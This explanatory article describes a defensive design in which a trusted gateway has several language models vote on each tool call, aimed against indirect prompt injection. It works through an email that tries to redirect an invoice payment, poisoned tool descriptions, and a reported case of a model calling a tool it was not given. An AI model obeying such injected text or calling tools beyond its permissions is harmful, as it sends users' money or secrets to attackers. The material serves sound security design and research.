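# Voting across several language models as a defence against prompt injection in tool-calling agents

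## Tool-calling agents and prompt injection

Voting across several language models is a proposed defence against prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider's text makes a language model act against the person using it. The defence is for AI agents, which are programs that run a large language model in a loop and give it tools for actions such as paying a bill. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that takes in information from its environment, keeps state over several turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. Tools make injection dangerous because an agent that follows an injected instruction may send money to a stranger, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer.

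### From request to tool call

A tool call is a structured request by a model to run a named function with given arguments. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the model only outputs the request, ordinary code runs the function, and the result goes back into the conversation.

Suppose an assistant has access to its user's email and bank account, and the user asks it to summarise the inbox and pay the invoice from a printing firm. The invoice is for $480, payable to account 1111. One turn, from the user's message to the finished answer, goes like this:

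1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain English and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes. Here the tools are `read_inbox` and `send_payment`.
2. The model outputs a call to `read_inbox`, along with a signal that it has stopped in order to use a tool.
3. The application fetches the emails.
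4. The application sends a new request, which contains the original messages, the model's call and the text of the emails.
5. The model outputs `send_payment(account="1111", amount=480)`. The application makes the payment and returns a confirmation in the same way.
6. The model writes the summary. It makes no further call, and the loop ends.

OpenAI's *Function calling* gives much the same flow in five steps, so the loop is not a quirk of one vendor.

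No money moves until ordinary software runs the payment call that the model has output. Before then, a gateway, which is a trusted program between the models and the tools, can refuse the call. However, a gateway inside the application cannot block calls to tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search and code execution, because these have usually finished by the time the response reaches the application.

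### Why a sentence in an email can act as a command

When the application returns the emails, it adds their text to the same input as the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, the model's earlier output and any other tool results. The model processes this input as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token from everything before it.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, so David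 C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that somebody without those privileges manages to misuse. For example, a stranger who has no permission to pay bills from the user's account can email instructions to an assistant that does.

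Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags, which label it as coming from the developer, the user, the model's own reasoning or a tool, and they train the model to use tool output as information but never obey it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the roles a model assigns internally match those tags. They built "role probes", simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations which role it has assigned to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text inside different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

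The researchers then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model. The model's reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with all tags removed. With the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so the style of the text affected the scores far more than its tags did. The scores also tracked how often attacks succeeded. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most.

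This is good evidence for a mechanism, but probes need a model's internal activations, so outsiders can run them only on open models. Closed commercial models may differ. Training against injection clearly helps. The security writer Schneier (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. However, *Your AI agent can be compromised, you'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes an attack contest in which none of the 13 models proved immune. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the subject closely, still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. He points out that even 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack will fail.

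### Three routes for the injected text

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something intended to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in data that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, to make it act against its user's wishes. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, in which carefully composed emails got past a system's guardrails and made it silently leak sensitive files.

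An attacker can also poison a tool's description. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and the operator of an MCP server writes the descriptions of its tools. Chu notes that a malicious server can hide instructions in these descriptions and that the agent cannot distinguish such a server from a legitimate one. The application sends the descriptions with the user's first message, so the agent receives the hidden instructions before it opens any email.

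Voting is mainly a defence against indirect injection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual trust assumptions for this problem: the user, the model, the software that runs the tool calls and any installed defence are trustworthy, but the content that tools return is not.

### The invoice and the second account

An attacker then sends an email to the inbox, telling the assistant to pay the printing firm's invoice to account 9999. The attack succeeds if the model's next output is `send_payment(account="9999", amount=480)` and the application runs it.

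*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes the general pattern. The user gives an instruction, the agent calls a tool to fetch content that contains the attacker's instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows it. In the paper's cases, the attacker wants the agent to use a different tool from the one the user needed. For example, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and the attacker uses a fake review to try to make the agent book an appointment. The invoice case is harder because the user did ask for a payment. The agent calls the right tool with the right amount, but one argument is wrong. Ma and colleagues call this parameter injection.

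The user also never gave an account number, so the assistant has to find it in the emails. Ma and colleagues sort user requests by how much they leave open. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details. A "param-open" request specifies the action but leaves the agent to find details in the content it reads, as with the invoice. An "action-open" request lets the content determine the action too, as when a user tells the agent to do whatever a message asks. They found attack success much higher for action-open requests than for the other two kinds. The invoice is therefore not the easiest target, but telling the assistant to ignore what the emails say about payment can't make it safe, because some suppliers do change banks and announce it by email.

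### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

To find out how often such attacks work, researchers need many test cases and a reliable way to score them. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supplies both. It simulates workplaces in which an agent runs the full loop with working tools, and the agent's calls change the contents of mailboxes, calendars and bank accounts. Each of its four suites contains user tasks, which are legitimate requests, and injected tasks, which are actions an attacker might want the agent to take. Every combination of a user task and an injected task from the same suite is one test case.

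| Suite | What the agent handles | User tasks (2024) | Injected tasks (2024) | Pairs (2024) | Pairs (version 1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud drive | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | Team chat, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | Hotels, restaurants, car hire | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | Payments, bank statements | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

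The figures for version 1.2.1 come from *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection. All the growth is in Workspace. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy in the US government's data catalogue, added Workspace attacks on bulk data that the main project later adopted, and these probably account for at least part of the growth. Studies that quote 629 cases use a different version from those that quote 949, so their averages aren't directly comparable.

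The planted text goes where an outsider could plausibly have written it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives email bodies and file contents as examples, where the text is embedded in realistic material. One Banking task resembles the invoice example. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and an injected task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

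After each run, short programs do the scoring. One compares the simulated world before and after, looks at the agent's answer and decides whether the user's task succeeded. Another decides whether the attacker's goal came about. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge as well. They report three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
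- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task despite the injection, without harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of injection attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The last two need not add up to 100%. If the assistant pays nobody, both the user and the attacker have failed. If it pays account 1111 and then account 9999, it has arguably served both. *SecOPD*, which counts user-task success without the condition about side effects, notes that its measures can overlap.

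A model may have a low attack success rate because it is bad at completing tasks in general. In the original 2024 tests, Command R+ carried out the attacker's goal in about 1% of cases and GPT-4o in about 48%. But Command R+ completed only 25% of user tasks when no one was attacking, against 69% for GPT-4o. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task for the same reason that they fail at the user's. Anyone choosing models for a voting panel should therefore look at both the attack success rate and the share of user tasks completed without an attack.

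The scoring programs also have an advantage over any real gateway, because the benchmark specifies what the user wanted. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) pairs AgentDojo's injected tasks with ordinary situations in which a user would ask for the same action. For example, sending as much money as possible to a given account is theft in the benchmark, but a user moving savings to a better bank would do the same. The call alone therefore does not show whether it serves the user or an attacker. Some attacks do not need a harmful call. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a hotel listing containing an injection that makes the agent always recommend that hotel. An email could slant an inbox summary in the same way, and a check on tool calls would not detect it.

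AgentDojo is still in use, for example in *SecPO* (October 2026), but its usual attacks are now a weak test because they are fixed texts that a defence can learn to spot. Ma and colleagues built a version that rewrites each injection according to whether earlier attempts succeeded, and ran it against ten defences and five models. PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text for injections, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. An attack success rate measured with the fixed texts is therefore best treated as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. AgentDojo's tasks are also short, averaging three steps according to *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a harder benchmark.

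AgentDojo is most useful for studying a vote because it can test every model on identical cases. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four suites. Records like these allow a case-by-case check of whether models fail on the same injected text. An email that hijacks one model may have no effect on models trained separately by other developers. If so, a gateway that pays an invoice only when several such models agree on the account should stop the payment to account 9999.

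## How a gateway polls several models before a tool runs

The gateway sends the same conversation to n models, called replicas, and compares the tool calls they propose. It runs a call only if at least q replicas proposed it, where q is the quorum. In computer networking, sending the same message to every member of a group is called multicast.

In N-version programming, which predates language models, developers independently produce several implementations of one specification, run them in parallel and use a voting rule to mask the faults of any single version (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Google Research's *Framework for Multi-AI Orchestration via Task Arbitrage and Byzantine Consensus* (2026) describes a similar approach for AI, in which middleware sends high-risk tasks to several different models in parallel. The document is a defensive publication, which puts an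 idea on public record so that nobody else can patent it.

Database engineers often replicate the whole service, so that every copy carries out every command on its own data. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) explains why this does not work for agents. There is only one copy of the outside world an agent acts on, and a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Three full copies of the assistant would pay the printing firm three times. The gateway therefore replicates only the choice of the next call.

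### The procedure

1. **Freeze the history.** The gateway takes a snapshot of the developer's instructions, the user's message, every call it has run so far and every result.
2. **Multicast it.** The gateway sends the snapshot and one list of tools to all n models, and starts a timer.
3. **Collect proposals.** Each model replies with a tool call, with plain text or not at all. The gateway waits until the timer runs out or q matching calls have arrived.
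4. **Validate each call.** The gateway discards any call that names a tool outside the permitted list or whose arguments do not fit the tool's schema.
5. **Put the calls in canonical form.** The gateway rewrites each call in one standard notation, so that trivial differences in spelling disappear.
6. **Count matches.** The gateway groups identical calls and counts the models behind each group.
7. **Run the winning call once.** If a call has q votes, the gateway runs it with its own credentials. If no call has q votes, the gateway runs nothing and then retries, blocks the action or asks a person.
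8. **Append one result.** The gateway adds the call and its result to the shared history, identically for every replica, and returns to step 1.

The turn ends when at least q models reply with text and no tool call. The gateway then passes one model's text to the user. It can't easily hold a vote on that text, so a malicious email can still slant the inbox summary.

### The invoice with three models

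In this example, n = 3 and q = 2. The frozen history holds the user's request, the `read_inbox` call and the emails, including the printing firm's invoice with account 1111 and the attacker's message with account 9999. The table shows which account each model proposes to send the $480 to.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Count | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model fooled | 9999 | 1111 | 1111 | Two votes for 1111 | Pays the printing firm |
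| Two models fooled | 9999 | 9999 | 1111 | Two votes for 9999 | Pays the attacker |

When only model A is fooled, the other two outvote it and the user's bill gets paid. All three models then receive the same history, which includes both the payment to account 1111 and the attacker's email. In the next round, model A may again propose paying account 9999, and the proposal will fail unless another model makes it too. A long task therefore gives the email many chances to fool a second model.

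When models A and B are both fooled, the gateway follows its rules correctly and pays the attacker. Model C's vote is only logged. The developer could have the gateway stop and ask a person whenever any model disagrees, but that amounts to setting q = 3, and it would also have delayed the correct payment in the first run.

A model may obey a command in the attacker's email, or it may only mistake the email for a real notice that the supplier has changed banks. The gateway receives the same call in both cases. The second is an ordinary error of judgement, and training a model to ignore commands in tool results may do little to prevent it.

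### One input for every replica

The gateway freezes the history so that any difference between the proposals comes from the models. If each replica fetched the inbox separately, a new email could arrive between fetches, and the replicas would disagree because they had read different things.

The gateway has to send each model the same content in its provider's format, because providers format tools and messages differently. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), Yagubyan wrote tool schemas in OpenAI's format and converted them to each provider's format when the test ran. A voting gateway needs a similar conversion step, and a mistake in it could cause disagreements that look like differences in the models' judgement.

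The shared history should contain the calls the gateway ran and their results, but leave out any commentary a model wrote alongside its proposal. Otherwise, if model A is fooled and writes "the supplier has confirmed the new account", that sentence would reach models B and C in the next round as part of their own record.

Every model must also receive the same tool list, since a model can't propose a tool it hasn't been given. This means a malicious tool description reaches all the models at once. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) argues that existing defences concentrate on prompt injection and do not address threats in tool metadata. Voting has no specific defence against these threats either. A sensible precaution is to have a developer approve each description beforehand and the gateway refuse any that later changes.

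### Validation

Czapla (2026) showed in *The unauthorized tool call problem* that a model can call tools that are not on its list. He gave Claude Opus 4.6 a single tool, `read_url`, and told it in the chat that it could also use a function called `read_secret`. When he asked it to run `read_secret(2026)`, it made the call. Anthropic's interface passed the call on, and the function ran because he had switched off his own library's check. The behaviour was erratic, and the model declined when he added an exclamation mark to the first message. In another test, a model with permission only to list issues on GitHub, the code-hosting site, called a different function and obtained his email address.

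The gateway must check every tool name against the permitted list itself rather than rely on voting, because one planted sentence that names a real function could lead two replicas to call it.

Some providers offer a strict mode that forces a model's output to fit the schema. Czapla found that Anthropic's version accepted at most 20 strict tools. He notes that OpenAI's models, which usually run in such a mode, tend to put the forbidden request inside a permitted call, such as `read_url('read_secret("2026")')`. That call passes a schema check because the schema restricts only the shape of the arguments.

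Uncompromised models can also fail validation. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) tested six models on tool calling and found that DeepSeek produced a noticeable share of malformed calls and calls to invented tools, although its arguments were competitive on the tools it did have. It is safest for the gateway not to count an invalid call as a vote, because repairing the call would mean guessing what was intended and counting that guess towards the quorum.

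### When two calls count as the same

Suppose model B outputs `send_payment(account="1111", amount=480)` and model C outputs `send_payment(amount=480.00, account="1111", currency="USD")`. These strings don't match in a plain comparison. To put them in canonical form, the gateway sorts the arguments into a fixed order, fills in default values such as the currency, and writes all numbers, dates and addresses in one style. Both calls then become the same string.

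This step should remove only differences that cannot change what the tool does. Many contact searches ignore capitalization, but on some computers, file names that differ only in capitalization can refer to different files. Account numbers that differ by one digit refer to different accounts. The gateway should also run the canonical version of the call, so that it executes the same text it counted. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the same principle with cryptography: each voter signs a record that includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the exact proposal, so nobody can reuse the vote for another proposal.

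After this step, the designer still has to choose how strict the comparison should be:

| Matching rule | Two calls match when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every argument is the same | Harmless differences in wording prevent a quorum |
| Field by field | The arguments marked as critical are the same, such as account and amount | An attacker can put the harm in an argument that nobody marked |
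| Semantic | A language model judges that the calls mean the same | The judge makes mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool it |

Yagubyan's measurements show how hard it would be for honest models to satisfy an exact rule. He ran six models on 19 tasks, ten times each, and compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task. The sequences of tool names had an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The overlap between argument names and values averaged only 0.69, and it fell to 0.52 on deliberately vague requests. Different models would presumably agree less than repeated runs of one model, so these figures are probably optimistic for a vote.

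Yagubyan also found that variation in arguments did not predict whether a run succeeded, because much of it consisted of differences like "Alice" versus "alice". He calls this variation benign, but his agents were not under attack. In the invoice case, the attack changes only one argument, so a gateway must not ignore variation in an account number, though it can ignore variation in a search query.

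Field-by-field matching suits payments. The developer marks `account`, `amount` and `currency` as critical and lets an optional memo line differ. The developer has to do this for every tool, and a single fooled model can put any value in an unmarked field. The gateway can prevent this by dropping unmarked fields or filling them with fixed text.

A semantic rule needs less preparation. *D-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, includes a prompt that asks a model whether at least two of three answers mean the same thing, as "Jan 2023" and "January 2023" do. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 as a judge of tool calls. The model classified all 695 pairs of calls to different tools as contradictory. Of 343 pairs that used the same tool with different arguments, it judged 6.1% (about 21 pairs) equivalent, and some of these may have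 been. It also judged 2.3% of 1,602 pairs with identical arguments to be contradictory, an error that a string comparison would not make.

A semantic judge is therefore a poor choice for comparing account numbers, which ordinary code can do with certainty. The judge also reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so it is one more model that an injection can target.

#### Free text

An email body is the hardest argument to match. Yagubyan found that two runs gave identical final written answers less than 5% of the time, even when they had made the same tool calls. Email bodies are likely to vary in much the same way, so if the gateway required exact matches, almost no legitimate email would reach a quorum.

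For free text, exact matching would block most legitimate calls, because models that have not been fooled tend to word the same message differently. It would also let through some of the attacks that the vote is meant to stop, because an attacker can dictate the exact words in the injected text, and two fooled models that copy them will match. The same problem arises in a weaker form for any argument that models normally have to work out but an attacker can simply state.

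Designers have several ways round this:

- The gateway can require a match on the recipients and attachments and then take the body from one of the agreeing models. The vote then says nothing about the body, which could contain a malicious link or a copied password.
- It can use a semantic judge to compare the bodies. It must still send one of them, and a body that "means the same" may have an extra sentence. The *D-Mem* prompt has the judge copy one answer word for word from the majority group, which at least stops the judge from writing a new one.
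- It can restrict the agent to templates, such as a standard payment notice with blanks for the date and amount. The blanks are then ordinary fields.
- It can choose one draft and ask the other models to approve or reject that exact text, which turns this one decision into a panel review.

For emails to strangers, it seems most reasonable to match on recipients and then review the exact draft. Templates are stronger for routine messages.

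#### Calls in a different order

Before paying the invoice, one model might check the account balance and another might look up the supplier in the address book. Both plans are sound, but the next calls differ, so the gateway finds no match. A step-by-step comparison can heavily penalise a difference in order. Yagubyan's similarity score counts the edits needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, and two runs that make the same two calls in opposite orders score 0. He also found that 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps, so a gateway would face this problem early in a task.

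One remedy is to let each replica continue making read-only calls and to compare the first call from each that would change something. The replicas would then have read different things, so the gateway would have to merge their results or accept votes based on different evidence. Another remedy is to ask each model for all the calls it considers ready and to look for a call that appears on at least q lists. This works only when the calls can run in any order, as with reading the balance and reading the address book. It doesn't work for making a backup and deleting the original, because the backup has to be made first.

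### When no call reaches the quorum

If model B times out, the gateway should still require matching calls from A and C. If it took a majority of only the replies that arrived, an attacker could get a tool call approved by compromising one model and making the other two stall or refuse.

A refusal or a question is a meaningful reply, and some models ask questions far more readily than others. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* describes a cautious model that asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and so misses some calls it could have made, and a bolder one that picks the most plausible reading and is sometimes wrong. In the invoice case, a cautious model C might point out that the inbox contains two account numbers and ask which is right. If A proposes 9999 and B proposes 1111, no call has two votes and no payment is made, which is arguably better than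 making one.

The gateway then has three options, the first of which is to retry. This can help because a model's output varies from run to run and a timeout may have been an accident, but each retry also gives the attacker another chance to win the vote. If two models agree on the attacker's call in 2% of rounds and never agree on the right one, five independent rounds raise the attacker's chance to about 10%. It is therefore reasonable to retry once after a timeout, but not to retry repeatedly after a real disagreement.

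The gateway can block the call and tell the replicas that the action did not go ahead. In *LogAct*, an aborted action likewise goes back to the model, which then proposes something else. The gateway's message should include no other details, because listing the rival proposals would pass the fooled model's suggestion to the others.

The gateway can also ask a person. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a research system in which GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each receive the same context and vote on which idea to try next, and a scientist breaks ties after reading each model's reasons. For the invoice, the gateway could show the user both account numbers and the email each came from. Most users could then find out which is correct with one phone call to the printing firm. This option works best if the gateway uses it rarely because, as He and Yu warn, people who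 review dozens of harmless requests an hour begin to approve them carelessly.

### Which calls to put to a vote

Polling every model at every step is wasteful when most steps only read data. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* reserves its three-model vote for the two most important decisions and uses single models for routine work. *Multi-agent quorum*, AskBaily's account of its own system, lists five types of action that need two of three vendors' models to agree, including signing a contract and releasing money from escrow. If the models disagree, the system refers the decision to a named person.

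In replicated proposing, every model writes its own next call. A gateway can let one model work alone until it proposes a call that would change something. The gateway then holds that call back and sends all the other models the history up to, but not including, the proposal.

Letting the lead model make read-only calls without a vote saves a great deal of polling but weakens the defence in two ways. First, the lead model chooses what to read, so if it has been fooled, it could open the attacker's email and skip the genuine invoice. The other models would then vote based only on what it had read. Second, a read-only call can still do harm. Fetching a web page whose address contains a customer's password sends the password to whoever owns the page. A better rule is to require a vote for any call that changes something or sends information outside, which includes many web requests.

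He and Yu score each proposed change to a computer system rather than applying a yes-or-no rule. The score is the highest of several risks, including how irreversible the change is and how sensitive the data are, so one low risk can't offset a high one. The gateway then requires stronger agreement among the models for changes with higher scores. For a household assistant, a simple list of tools and a spending limit would probably be enough.

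### Panel review

Several of the systems above instead use panel review, in which one model proposes a call and other models vote to approve or reject it. This avoids the matching problem, even for email bodies and unusual orderings, because all the voters judge the same text. Some voters can also be ordinary rule-checking programs, as in *LogAct*, and injected instructions have no effect on them.

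But panel review can only stop a bad call. If model A is fooled and proposes account 9999, the reviewers can reject the payment, but the printing firm remains unpaid until model A proposes a correct call. With replicated proposing, models B and C each write the correct call, and the gateway runs it in the same round.

The two designs also differ in how untrusted text reaches the models. In replicated proposing, every model reads the emails directly, while in panel review the proposer reads them and the designer decides what the reviewers see. He and Yu give each reviewer the proposal, a record of what the proposer observed and did, a summary of its reasoning, and a read-only extract of the system's current state. They point out that an attacker can hide instructions for the reviewers in any part of the proposal or its supporting record, since the reviewers have to read both.

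In the invoice case, reviewers who see only the user's request and the proposed call have no grounds for preferring account 1111 to 9999, because the user never gave an account number. Showing them the emails would also expose them to the attacker's message. The best solution is to add evidence from a source that the attacker can't write to, such as the account to which the user paid the firm's last invoice. The gateway can fetch that record itself and show it to the reviewers, as He and Yu's control software does with system data. The same record would help in replicated proposing.

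The attacker also has to do different things to defeat the two arrangements. In replicated proposing, the attacker must get a second model to propose account 9999 without seeing another model's proposal. In panel review, the second model only has to approve a payment that has already been proposed, for the right amount and to a supplier the user named, with an email that seems to explain the new account. This looks easier to achieve, but a reviewer that only checks for fraud may be more likely to question the payment than a model that is carrying out the user's request, so this comparison alone does not settle which arrangement is safer.

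### What the models must not reach

The vote works as a defence only if no model can bypass it. The gateway must hold the only credentials for the bank account, and the developer must switch off any tools that run on a model provider's own servers, because the gateway can't block those. Only an administrator should be able to change q or the list of permitted tools, as *LogAct* requires for changes to voting policy.

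Balakrishnan and colleagues run the voters and the component that executes model-written code on separate infrastructure with separate identities. If that component could reach the voters, it could replace them with fake ones that approve everything, which the team regards as the worst case. In a design by He and Yu, the component that executes changes also guards against a corrupt vote counter. It recomputes which reviewers should have voted and rejects a result from any other group.

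A gateway may crash just after sending a payment order and restart with no record of whether the payment went through. *LogAct* aims to run each action at most once, so after a crash it has the agent examine what happened before doing anything more. A gateway could also attach a unique reference to each payment so that the bank ignores duplicates. Votes should expire too. He and Yu tie each vote to a numbered state of the system, and an approval lapses when that state changes.

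The replicas must not see each other's votes, even though models often improve when they read each other's reasoning. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three models first answer 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, most of them give the correct answer, 13. In the paper's tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the small model Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of 100 answers after such an exchange, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%.

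Llama's readiness to change its answer helped there, but it would be a weakness under attack, since a fooled model could persuade it to choose account 9999. Ruan and colleagues assume that a failed model stops responding, so their guarantees do not cover one that argues for the wrong answer. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested hostile participants in a simple game where language-model agents exchanged messages to settle on a number. A single disruptive agent was enough to make agreement collapse. Such a failure would block a payment rather than misdirect it, but it is still a good reason to hide each model's vote from the others. *The Star Chamber*, a code-review tool described on Mozilla.ai's blog, sends code to Claude, GPT and Gemini in parallel without showing any model the others' answers.

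The design also depends on parties outside the gateway. The tools must work as described. With three model providers, three companies receive the user's emails and must keep them private. The user's request must also be honest and informed. If a fraudster has persuaded the user by phone to pay account 9999, all the models may correctly approve the payment because the user asked for it. *LogAct* does not rely on the user in this way and expects its voters to catch unsafe user requests as well.

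The gateway relies on fewer than q models proposing the attacker's call in the same round, not on any particular model being trustworthy.

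## What a vote guarantees, in theory

The required quorum size depends on how many models are fooled at once. A model counts as "fooled" if it proposes the attacker's call, whether it obeyed a hidden command or believed a false notice. Let f be the number of fooled models in a given round.

### Counting votes

In the worst case, all f fooled models propose the same call. An attacker can easily arrange this, because the email can state the account number. The gateway is safe if f votes fall short of the quorum, so q must be at least f + 1. For the user's task to proceed, the other n − f models must reach the quorum on their own, so q can be at most n − f. Both conditions can hold only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, which means n ≥ 2f + 1. A gateway therefore needs three models to tolerate one fooled model and five to tolerate two.

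The progress condition also assumes that the remaining models all propose the same call, which safety does not require. If these models word an email differently or choose a different order of steps, the gateway may find no quorum even when f = 0.

With five models and f = 1, the two conditions allow a quorum of 2, 3 or 4. A quorum of 2 is a poor choice because two pairs of models could each vote for a different call, leaving the gateway with two winners. Setting q above n/2 prevents this, since each model has one vote.

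An attacker may also want to stop a legitimate action. If n − q + 1 models fail to propose the right call, only q − 1 votes remain and the gateway runs nothing.

| Quorum | Fooled models needed to force a bad call | Deviating models needed to block a good call |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to n + 1. So for a panel of fixed size, raising the quorum by one means an attacker needs one more model for theft and one fewer for sabotage.

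An attacker who wants to block a payment also doesn't need the deviating models to agree with one another. Some can refuse, others can ask a question and others can write nonsense, whereas forcing a payment requires several models to write the same account number. Under a 3 of 3 rule, an email claiming that the printing firm's invoice is in dispute could hold up the payment by changing a single model's output. Paying a bill a day late is only a nuisance, but unanimity would be a poor rule for an agent that cancels stolen bank cards, because that agent can do serious harm by failing to act.

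### Why Byzantine agreement needs more participants

Designers of distributed systems often work with a stricter requirement of at least 3f + 1 participants, where f is the number that are Byzantine. A Byzantine participant may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different participants. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states the classical theorem that participants who exchange messages in synchronised rounds, with a reliable link between every pair, can be sure of exact agreement if and only if there are at least 3f + 1 of them.

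An example without a gateway shows why the extra participants are needed. Three models send their votes to one another, and each can make a payment if it counts two matching votes. Model A votes for account 1111. Model B mistakenly votes for 2222, the printing firm's old account. Model C is hostile and sends A a vote for 1111 and B a vote for 2222. A and B each count two matching votes, so the user pays twice. Comparing the votes they received would not resolve the conflict. If A reports that C voted for 1111, B cannot determine whether C sent two different votes or A is misreporting C's vote.

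With four models and a quorum of three, this attack fails. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at most one of those is hostile. For two accounts to win, an honest model would have to vote for both. The same argument works for n models, of which up to f are hostile. The quorum can be at most n − f if the honest models are to reach it alone, and two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. The shared members must outnumber the f hostile ones, so n − 2f > f, which gives n ≥ 3f + 1.

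A gateway removes the Byzantine problem because every model sends one vote to one counter, but the defence then depends entirely on that counter. An operator who ran several copies of the gateway, in case an attacker broke into one, would face the same problem among the copies.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Lyzr, also arrives at 2f + 1, but by treating model errors as crash faults, meaning wrong but not adversarial. That reasoning does not apply to prompt injection, where an attacker steers the errors. The smaller number is still correct for a gateway, because it follows from having a trusted counter.

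The Byzantine theorem guarantees only that some procedure for reaching agreement exists. Anand and Pappas tested whether language models find one when told to agree. They had 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, exchange proposals to try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, while hostile copies tried to prevent agreement. In theory, 15 honest participants can reach agreement despite seven hostile ones. In one set of ten trials, the honest copies agreed seven times with no hostile copies and only once with two. When ordinary code removed the highest and lowest proposals before each round, the honest copies agreed in all ten trials with two hostile copies.

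That filter would not work for account numbers, since an account number halfway between two others means nothing. But the result is a good reason to have code count the votes, as the gateway does, rather than ask the models to negotiate.

### If models failed independently

The counting rules do not say how often f reaches q. The simplest assumption is that each model has the same chance p of being fooled and that the models fail independently, so knowing that one model was fooled says nothing about the others. The chance that at least q of n models are fooled is then

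P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = q to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of n.

Take p = 10%. A 2 of 3 vote fails when exactly two models are fooled or when all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

A 3 of 3 vote fails only when all three models are fooled, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. However, the 3 of 3 gateway pays the right account only 72.9% of the time, because all three models must get it right, and it pays nobody 27% of the time. The 2 of 3 gateway pays the right account 97.2% of the time.

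Patel and colleagues use this kind of calculation to argue that five voters can reduce an error rate of 5% to 0.11%. They assume that runs with different random seeds err independently and that models that err do not systematically give the same wrong answer. They also analyse what happens if errors are correlated.

Both assumptions are doubtful under prompt injection, though they may be reasonable when models simply misread a document. A new random seed changes how a model samples its output, but the model still reads the same malicious email. The email also pushes every model toward the same wrong answer.

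### Some inputs are harder than others

N-version programming, the older practice of voting among separately written programs, originally relied on the same assumption of independence. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why separate development does not justify that assumption.

The theory starts from a large population of programs that different programmers might have written. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of that population that fails on x. For prompt injection, x is the payload, meaning the injected text together with the task it interferes with, and θ(x) is the share of models that it fools.

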